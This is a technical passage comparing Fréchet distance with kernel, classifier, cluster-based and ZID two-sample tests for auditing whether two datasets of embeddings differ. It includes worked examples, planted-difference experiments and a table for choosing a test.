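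- **Length and grammar.** *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) reports that cutting texts to a third of their length affected cluster-based scores more than removing every "a" and "the". Text without articles even scored as closer to human writing than the output of the language model GPT-2 XL.
- **Encoder strength.** *ACTG-ARL* scored one synthetic dataset with several encoders. The weaker ones made it look more similar to the real data than a stronger, more recent encoder did.

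Generated text usually gets worse as it gets longer, but *MAUVE* (2021), which introduced the MAUVE score, reports that FD on GPT-2 embeddings fell with length for some generation methods. The paper concludes that FD is unsuitable for text. That may be too strong, because longer texts could have less varied embeddings, which would lower both the scale of FD and its sampling error. An internal baseline at each length would help show whether this happened.

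FD could miss or exaggerate a difference in language, depending on the encoder. Some multilingual encoders learn to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors, so FD would miss a change of language. With an encoder trained mostly on English, FD would probably exaggerate it. Translating half of one dataset and computing FD between the two halves would show which happens with a given encoder.

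Simple counts can detect some of the differences that the measure misses. *Measuring the Measuring Tools* (Kour, Ackerman and colleagues, 2022) found that newer measures were better at detecting differences in meaning, while classical ones were more sensitive to surface changes in the text. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, recommends comparing the distributions of text length separately. Counts of languages, characters and file formats are just as easy to compare.

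### Finding the directions that differ

FD adds up differences of every kind, so even a reliable excess doesn't tell an auditor what differs. Lee and Kim's decomposition from October 2026 can help. Let *T* be the cheapest move from the first fitted Gaussian to the second. It has the form *T*(*x*) = μ₂ + *L*(*x* − μ₁), where the matrix *L* stretches the first cloud into the shape of the second. The contribution of a direction *w*, a vector of length one, is the average squared movement along it:

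$$\mathrm{FD}(w)=E\big[(w^\top(x-T(x)))^2\big]=w^\top M w,$$

$$M=(\mu_1-\mu_2)(\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top+(I-L)\,\Sigma_1\,(I-L).$$

The eigenvectors of *M* with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that contribute most to the Fréchet distance. One part of *M* measures the shift in the mean, and the other measures the change in spread.

In the comparison of generated images with COCO photographs, one of 2,048 directions accounted for 24.0% of the distance, and 85% of that direction's contribution came from the mean shift. To interpret this direction, Lee and Kim wrote opposing descriptions for 24 concepts, such as a single clean subject versus a cluttered scene. For each concept, they used CLIP to find the 10% of photographs that best matched each description, and used the difference between the two groups' average Inception features as the concept's direction. They then approximated the original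 direction with a combination of a few concept directions. Simple composition was the dominant concept in this combination, which had a cosine similarity of 0.74 to the original direction, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The label "simple composition" is only approximate, because the direction for simple composition on its own carried 10.9% of the distance, compared with 24.0% for the direction given that label. With DINOv2 instead of Inception-v3, the largest direction carried 14.0% of the distance and again mainly reflected simple composition.

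The decomposition can also show that a plausible explanation accounts for little of the distance. Earlier work had partly attributed the distance between generated and real proteins to a lack of beta sheets, a common structural element, and 58% of the generated proteins that Lee and Kim examined had none. But the direction from alpha helices to beta sheets accounted for only 5.5% of the distance, while 66% came from a direction along which the generated proteins were too regular.

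A dataset auditor could use the method like this:

1. Compute *M* for samples of A and B, and find its largest eigenvectors.
2. Do the same for two halves of A, to see how much a single direction can carry by chance.
3. For each direction above that level, project new items from both datasets onto it and read or view the items at the two ends.
4. Check whether the position along the direction follows something already recorded, such as text length, year, source or file format.

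The second step matters because sampling error also contributes to FD along each direction. In the 512-dimensional example with 10,000 items per sample and a mean shift of 5, FD averages 18.2. The shifted direction accounts for about 5.1 of this, or 28%. The remaining 13.1 is spread over the other 511 directions, at about 0.026 each. Between two halves of A, the largest contribution from any direction would be only about 0.14. The shift is therefore easy to locate, although most of the total is sampling error.

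A direction can contribute to the total even if the two datasets look identical along it. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where only the correlations differed, each coordinate contributes 0.8 to the total of 1.6. An auditor should therefore also plot pairs of directions. The method also can't recover differences that don't affect the means or covariances.

### The same change with different reference datasets

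A fall in FD doesn't mean that a dataset has improved. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 15 to 50 steps. More steps generally gave better images according to ImageReward, a model trained to predict human preferences. As the images improved, FID fell against two collections of faces, rose against COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, and hardly changed against MJHQ-30K. The pattern also depended on the reference dataset when they used DINOv2 features or a kernel distance.

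Lee and Pak connect how FID responds to the number of steps with how tightly each reference dataset clusters and how many directions it spreads over. Their measure of clustering accounted for 71% of the variation in that response. However, six datasets are few for such an analysis, and COCO fits the pattern poorly. It is slightly more concentrated than MJHQ-30K on both measures, but FID rose on COCO and stayed flat on MJHQ-30K.

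Lee and Kim's later analysis explains this more directly. In all six comparisons, extra steps moved the average generated image in a similar direction, towards simpler scenes. This took it further from the average COCO photograph but closer to the average face portrait.

If someone cleans dataset B by removing cluttered pictures, its distance to a collection of portraits may fall while its distance to COCO rises. An auditor who wants to know whether the cleaning improved B needs a separate measure of quality.

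### Planting a known difference

An internal baseline can't reveal these blind spots, because it compares the two halves of A with the same encoder and formula as the cross-set comparison. For 10,000 values each from the coin and the normal variable, the baselines are 0.0002 and 0.0003, and the cross-set distance is 0.00025, exactly their average, so the excess is zero. The baselines also can't show that part of an excess comes from preprocessing, such as compression.

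A better check is to create a difference of known size and see whether FD responds:

1. Choose a difference that would matter, such as a missing topic or 1% of texts from another source.
2. Draw two disjoint samples from A, and introduce the difference into one of them. Change the original texts or images, not their embeddings.
3. Process both samples in the usual way and compute FD.
4. Repeat with new samples and differences of several sizes, and find the smallest one that reliably raises FD above the internal baseline.
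5. Do the same with a change that shouldn't matter, such as saving the images in another format.

Changing the original items tests the encoder and the formula together. *Characterizing how 'distributional' NLP corpora distance metrics are* (2023) describes a narrower test that changes only the embeddings. The test moves 10% of the points in one set by increasing amounts, or moves an increasing share of them by a fixed amount, and repeats each change 20 times. This shows how a distance responds to the size of a shift and the share of points shifted, but not whether an encoder would turn a real difference between texts into such a shift.

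Bischoff and colleagues tested whether FID detects missing classes by comparing ImageNet's test images with generated images from only some of its 1,000 classes. FID was clearly higher with few classes, but with about 800 it was no higher than when they removed the same share of images at random. In a set-up like this, FID could fail to detect that a dataset lacks a fifth of its classes.

The check can also help with choosing an encoder. Lee and Kim repeated an earlier experiment on 2,048 real video clips. They blurred one copy of the clips equally in every frame and another copy differently from frame to frame, which adds flicker. With I3D, the usual video encoder, the flickering copy's FD was 41% higher than the steadily blurred copy's at the mildest level of blur and only 7% higher at the harshest. With VideoMAE-v2, it was 2.8 to 3.6 times as high. VideoMAE-v2 is therefore the better choice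 for someone who cares about motion.

If FD doesn't respond to a planted difference, a small excess is no evidence that the real datasets agree in that respect. For LAION-mi, adding the telltale characters to a few captions would have shown whether the check could detect them. If the check misses a planted difference, the auditor can try another encoder or test for the difference directly, for instance by counting the characters.

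## When do other two-sample tests do better?

FD compares two sets of embeddings through their means and covariances. Other tests compare the same embeddings using kernels, classifiers or cluster counts. Changing the test can change how many items the comparison needs, how long it takes and which differences it detects, but it can't recover information that the encoder has lost.

### Kernel distances

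A kernel is a function *k*(*x*, *y*) that measures how similar two embeddings are. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each dataset with the average similarity between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=E\,k(x,x')+E\,k(y,y')-2\,E\,k(x,y),$$

where *x* and *x*′ are independent items from A, and *y* and *y*′ are independent items from B. If A and B have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and MMD is zero. With some kernels, called characteristic, this is the only way it can be zero. One of them is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖*x*−*y*‖²/(2σ²)), whose bandwidth σ sets how far apart two items can be and still count as similar.

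The fair coin and the standard normal variable have an FD of zero, but their MMD² is about 0.044 with a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1. This follows from the average similarities, which are 0.568 within the coin's values, 0.577 within the normal values and 0.551 between the two.

The usual estimator replaces each average with an average over pairs of sampled items:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

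The first two sums leave out each item's similarity to itself, because including it would inflate the averages within the datasets. This makes the estimate unbiased at any sample size. The estimate requires no covariance matrix and doesn't assume that the embeddings are Gaussian.

Bińkowski and colleagues used this estimator for the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which applies the cubic kernel (*x*·*y*/*d* + 1)³ to Inception features. This kernel isn't characteristic, because it compares only the first three moments. The coin and the normal variable agree in all three, so their KID would be zero too.

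KID's computation time grows as *n*²*d*, so doubling the sample size quadruples the time. Bińkowski and colleagues recommend averaging KID over small samples, and in their experiments they averaged it over 100 draws of 1,000 images.

### Unbiased estimates still need a null distribution

An unbiased estimate of a kernel distance averages zero when two distributions match, but any single estimate will be somewhat above or below zero. In one of Chen's comparisons, two sets of 200 real CIFAR-10 images had a KID of 0.0004. That number alone doesn't show whether the sets come from different distributions, so a kernel distance needs a permutation test just as FD does.

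The test is usually much faster with a kernel, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the similarities between items. A program can compute the similarities once and add them up differently after each shuffle. In *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026) timed tests with 500 shuffles on 2,048-dimensional embeddings. A test with a single kernel took less than a second with 780 items per sample and up to 90 seconds with 10,000.

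The choice of kernel matters more than the lack of bias. The table compares three ways B could differ from A in the 512-dimensional example, each with a true FD of about 4.7. Each entry is the expected excess divided by the standard deviation of the internal baseline, with 10,000 items per sample. The entries are calculated with approximate formulas for Gaussian embeddings centred on zero.

| Difference in B | FD | KID's cubic kernel | Gaussian kernel, median bandwidth |
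|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted mean | 90 | 740 | 730 |
| 20% more variance in every direction | 90 | 6 | 380 |
| 19% more variance in half of the directions, 19% less in the rest | 90 | 6 | 1 |

The median bandwidth, a common default, sets σ to the median distance between items. Both kernels detect the shift far better than FD does, because sampling error in the covariances affects them much less. FD is far better at detecting the change in the last row.

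An identity that Radzikowski and Modrzejewski derive explains KID's results:

$$\mathrm{KID}=\frac{3}{d}\|\Delta\mu\|^2+\frac{3}{d^2}\|\Delta M_2\|^2+\frac{1}{d^3}\|\Delta M_3\|^2.$$

Here Δμ is the difference in means, and Δ*M*₂ and Δ*M*₃ are the differences in the second and third moments. KID includes covariance differences but multiplies them by an extra factor of 1/*d*, so noise can easily hide them. With a wide bandwidth, the Gaussian kernel also depends mainly on the means. Its next term depends strongly on the difference in total variance, which is large in the second row. In the last row, the increases and decreases in variance cancel.

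### CMMD and the choice of bandwidth

*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana et al., 2024) changes both the encoder and the formula used in FID. Its measure, CMMD, is the squared MMD between CLIP image embeddings, computed with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 10 and multiplied by 1,000 for readability.

*Rethinking FID* compares CMMD with FID by adding increasing noise to the compressed representation from which VQGAN, an image model, reconstructs pictures. CMMD rose steadily with the noise, but FID fell at the first few levels, wrongly indicating that the pictures had improved. *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (2024) reports that CMMD also rises with blur, pixel noise and JPEG compression. A higher CMMD, like a higher FID, could therefore reflect a difference in file format rather than content.

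Jayasumana and colleagues also compared the full version of Muse, an image generator, with a version that they stopped early to make its images worse. Human raters preferred the full version's images 92.5% of the time. CMMD also gave the full version the better (lower) score, 0.721 against 0.951, but FID gave the better score to the early-stopped version, 18.42 against 21.40. KID ranked the two versions the same way as FID, even though it is an MMD like CMMD. The improvement therefore probably comes from CLIP rather than the formula, which fits the finding by Stein and colleagues that the encoder matters more. For medical images, *M3-Score* (2026) cautions that CLIP was trained on natural images.

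CMMD's bandwidth is also very wide for CLIP embeddings, which have length one in this set-up. The kernel can be written as

$$e^{-0.01}\,e^{0.01\,x\cdot y}\approx 0.99\left(1+0.01\,(x\cdot y)+0.00005\,(x\cdot y)^2+\dots\right).$$

The term in *x*·*y* compares the means. The squared term, which also depends on the covariances, has 1/200 of the first term's weight. CMMD is therefore close to ten times the squared distance between the two average embeddings.

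In principle, the Gaussian kernel captures differences of every order. The supplement illustrates this with a series that leaves out the bandwidth. At CMMD's bandwidth of 10, the higher-order terms are tiny. In the main paper, MMD reaches 244.9 for two-dimensional distributions with the same mean and covariance, while FD stays at zero. This example doesn't show how CMMD behaves on CLIP embeddings, which have length one, because CMMD can't exceed about 40 at that length and bandwidth. An auditor who wants to compare more than averages needs a narrower kernel.

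### Classifier tests

If a classifier can tell A's items from B's better than chance, the two distributions differ. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) develops this idea into a general test:

1. Label every item by its dataset and split each dataset into a training half and a held-out half, keeping related items together.
2. Train a classifier on the training halves.
3. Measure its accuracy on equal numbers of held-out items from A and B.
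4. Compare the accuracy with 50%, using a permutation test on the held-out labels, or the binomial distribution if the held-out items are independent.

With *m* held-out items, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard deviation of 50/√*m* percentage points. For 10,000 items that is 0.5 points, so an accuracy above about 50.8% is significant at the 5% level. With that many items, the 53.3% that Qi and colleagues reported for LAION-mi would be more than six standard deviations above chance.

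The test makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but its power depends on the classifier. For the earlier shift of half a standard deviation in one of 512 coordinates, with 10,000 items per dataset, a classifier that assigns each item to the nearer training mean would be right about 57% of the time. This is nearly 15 standard deviations above chance, compared with 4.8 for FD. The same classifier would miss a difference in covariance, because detecting one requires a more flexible model and usually more training data.

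A classifier can also detect differences that FD can't, such as the one between the coin and the normal variable. It doesn't need embeddings, as the blind attack on LAION-mi's captions showed. The auditor can start looking for the cause of a difference in the items that the classifier labels most confidently.

The classifier test's main weakness is small datasets. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that the training items can't be used to compute the test statistic, and that counting right and wrong answers loses power. A barely correct answer counts as much as a confident one. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the classifier's probabilities instead. The odds that an item came from A rather than B are proportional to the ratio of the two distributions' densities at that point, so using the probabilities approximates a likelihood-ratio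 test.

### Measures for text

MAUVE groups the embeddings into clusters and computes the share of each dataset in each cluster. It then uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, to compare each set of shares with a range of mixtures of the two. These divergences form a curve, and the score is the area under it, which is 1 if the shares are identical.

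MAUVE compares the share of each dataset that falls in each cluster of embeddings. It can therefore detect a change in the mix of topics even when the mean and covariance stay the same, but not a change within clusters that leaves the shares the same. Two halves of the same corpus also score below 1 because their shares differ by chance, so MAUVE needs an internal baseline too.

Kour and colleagues compared MAUVE with FD and other measures on corpora whose order of similarity they knew. They mixed sentences from two sources in gradually changing proportions to make 12 corpora of 100 sentences each. If the proportions of one pair of corpora lie within the range spanned by another pair, the first pair should be closer together. The table gives the share of these comparisons that each measure ordered correctly.

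| Measure | Assistant requests and banking queries | Flight requests and Yahoo questions |
|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 88.8% | 97.7% |
| Word counts (chi-squared) | 85.2% | 93.5% |
| FD | 81.0% | 90.4% |
| Support vector machine classifier | 70.1% | 82.7% |

MAUVE did best on both pairs of sources. Word counts came second of the four, required no encoder, and ran about 50 times faster than FD, even excluding FD's embedding time. The classifier's low score is unsurprising with only 100 sentences per corpus.

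These tests evaluate ranking at equal sample sizes, so much of FD's finite-sample bias cancels. When Kour and colleagues varied the sample size, FD was among the measures furthest from their large-sample values. When the two samples differed in size, FD overestimated the distance and MAUVE underestimated it.

In another experiment, a language model was trained on news headlines in steps, and its output was compared with real headlines after each step. The distance between random samples of the real headlines served as an internal baseline. FD still distinguished generated from real text after many training steps. It was one of the more sensitive measures at this, despite its lower ranking accuracy.

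### Planted changes at equal sample sizes

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski tested which changes each distance detects in embeddings of music, audio and images. They drew two separate samples from one collection, changed the second in a known way and ran a permutation test at the 5% level. The main changes were:

- a shift of the mean;
- a contraction, which moves every item 10% closer to the mean;
- a rotation, which keeps the mean and total variance but changes which features vary together.

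They chose the strengths so that the rotation moved the distribution at least as far in Wasserstein distance as the shift did. They also tested removing half of one of ten clusters of items. In one version, they halved the largest cluster and then restored the original mean. In the other, they halved the cluster whose loss moved the mean least.

The table shows how often each test detected the main changes and the loss from the largest cluster, with 780 items per sample. Each cell gives the result for CLaMP 2 (a music encoder with 768 dimensions), then for VGGish (an audio encoder with 128 dimensions). The MMDAgg test combines many kernels and bandwidths.

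| Planted change | FD | KID's kernel | Gaussian kernel, median bandwidth | MMDAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted mean | 100%, 90% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | not run |
| Contraction | 100%, 85% | 15%, 15% | 100%, 100% | not run |
| Rotation | 100%, 100% | 5%, 10% | 10%, 20% | 90%, 100% |
| Half of largest cluster missing, mean restored | 45%, 5% | 4%, 0% | 8%, 5% | 48%, 0% |

Of the three standard distances, only FD reliably detected all of the main changes. The median-bandwidth kernel missed most rotations, and KID's kernel missed most contractions as well. No test reliably detected the loss of half a cluster in both spaces. When Radzikowski and Modrzejewski removed half of the cluster that affected the mean least, FD detected the loss in 5% to 20% of runs, depending on the encoder, and no kernel test detected it in more than 14%.

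On the two encoders with 2,048 dimensions, FD used only 390 items per sample and detected the main changes in 25% to 80% of runs. The kernel tests detected every mean shift on these encoders, but they used 780 items, so the comparison isn't equal.

More data or a different bandwidth can fix some of the kernels' failures. On Inception features of CIFAR-10, the median-bandwidth test detected the rotation in 3 of 20 runs with 780 images, 17 of 20 with 5,000 and all 10 runs with 10,000. In the music and audio spaces, a much narrower Gaussian kernel detected it in at least 18 of 20 runs with 780 items, but the test began to miss mean shifts if the bandwidth was too narrow. MMDAgg avoids choosing one bandwidth but takes about 16 times as long as a single kernel.

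Narrow kernels are also sensitive to duplicates, because they give most of their weight to very close pairs. When 5% of one sample was copied from the other, a narrow-kernel distance fell by 3.3 to 3.8 standard deviations of its baseline, while FD fell by only 0.8 to 1.4. A narrow kernel is therefore useful for screening datasets for overlap, but only a search for matching items can confirm it.

The choice of test often matters less for obvious differences. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski also compared real generators with their training data or with each other, and almost every test detected every difference.

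### Detecting whether variety rose or fell

FD and MMD stay the same if you swap A and B, so they can't show which dataset is more varied. Chen's ZID adds this information by computing the total similarity within A and within B, using each of three similarity measures, and comparing both totals with their values after shuffling.

If B has shrunk towards its mean, its items are more similar to each other than items in a random group would be, and A's are less similar. MMD adds these two deviations, so they can largely cancel. ZID also takes their difference, and the sign of the difference shows which set is more spread out. It combines the three sums and three differences into one score and runs a permutation test on that score to get the p-value.

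Chen tested ZID on CIFAR-10 with only 200 images per sample, after reducing the Inception features to 128 dimensions. The table gives the share of 300 runs in which each test detected a planted change.

| Planted change | FD | KID | Neural-network classifier | ZID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of ten classes missing | 93% | 88% | 15% | 85% |
| Shifted mean | 67% | 97% | 11% | 91% |
| Every item 5% closer to the mean | 8% | 6% | 3% | 97% |
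| Added noise | 7% | 7% | 5% | 68% |

FD was the best of these tests at detecting missing classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, with half of the 200 classes missing, it detected the loss 94% of the time, compared with 80% for ZID. In a separate comparison with ZID and twelve established measures, FD was also the best at detecting a change in linear dependence, which it detected 87% of the time.

Fréchet distance (FD) did badly when the variance fell, because the sampling error fell too. When Chen compared a mild collapse in variety with a severe one, FD gave the severe one the larger distance in only 27% of cases. FD also couldn't rank pairs of changes that left the mean and covariance the same, while ZID ordered 83% to 100% of those pairs correctly.

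FD can detect the loss of a large, distinctive group and still miss the loss of a smaller one, so the two studies' findings on missing groups don't conflict. Chen removed a fifth of CIFAR-10's classes, while Radzikowski and Modrzejewski removed half of a single cluster and, in one version, restored the mean.

In Chen's experiments, ZID is the best choice when the kind of difference is unknown, though specialized tests do better on several individual changes. Chen also helped develop the methods behind ZID's three similarity measures, so an independent comparison would be useful. ZID doesn't always identify the direction of a difference. For images from one diffusion model, the similarity measures gave conflicting results on whether variety had risen or fallen, and ZID didn't identify a direction.

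### Comparing pairs instead of single items

Some datasets consist of pairs, such as the images and captions in LAION-mi. Testing the images and captions separately misses differences in how well they match. A kernel can compare whole pairs by multiplying the similarity of two images by the similarity of their captions.

*PromptSplit* (Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia, 2026) uses such a product kernel to compare sets of pairs, each made up of a prompt and a generative model's output. It finds the directions in which two sets differ most, and uses these to identify the kinds of prompt to which two models respond differently. The same method could show an auditor which kinds of image have unusual captions in one dataset.

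### Choosing a test

The sample sizes below are rough guides from these experiments and the 512-dimensional example. Subtle differences need more data.

| Question | Items per dataset | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Do the average embeddings differ? | A few hundred | KID, or the mean term of FD |
| Is one dataset more varied? | A few hundred | ZID, or a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth if the direction doesn't matter |
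| Do different features vary together? | At least as many as the embedding has dimensions | FD; MMDAgg if there are fewer items |
| Is a large class or topic missing? | A few hundred | FD or KID |
| Is a small group missing or unusual? | Thousands | A classifier on the embeddings and the raw items, after a trial with a planted difference |
| Do the datasets differ in any way? | A few hundred or more | MMDAgg or ZID |
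| Which text corpus is most similar to a reference? | About 1,000 | MAUVE and word counts |
| Do the datasets share items? | Any number | A narrow Gaussian kernel as a screen, then a search for matching items |
| How large is the difference in means and covariances? | Many times the number of dimensions | The FD excess, with extrapolation if necessary |
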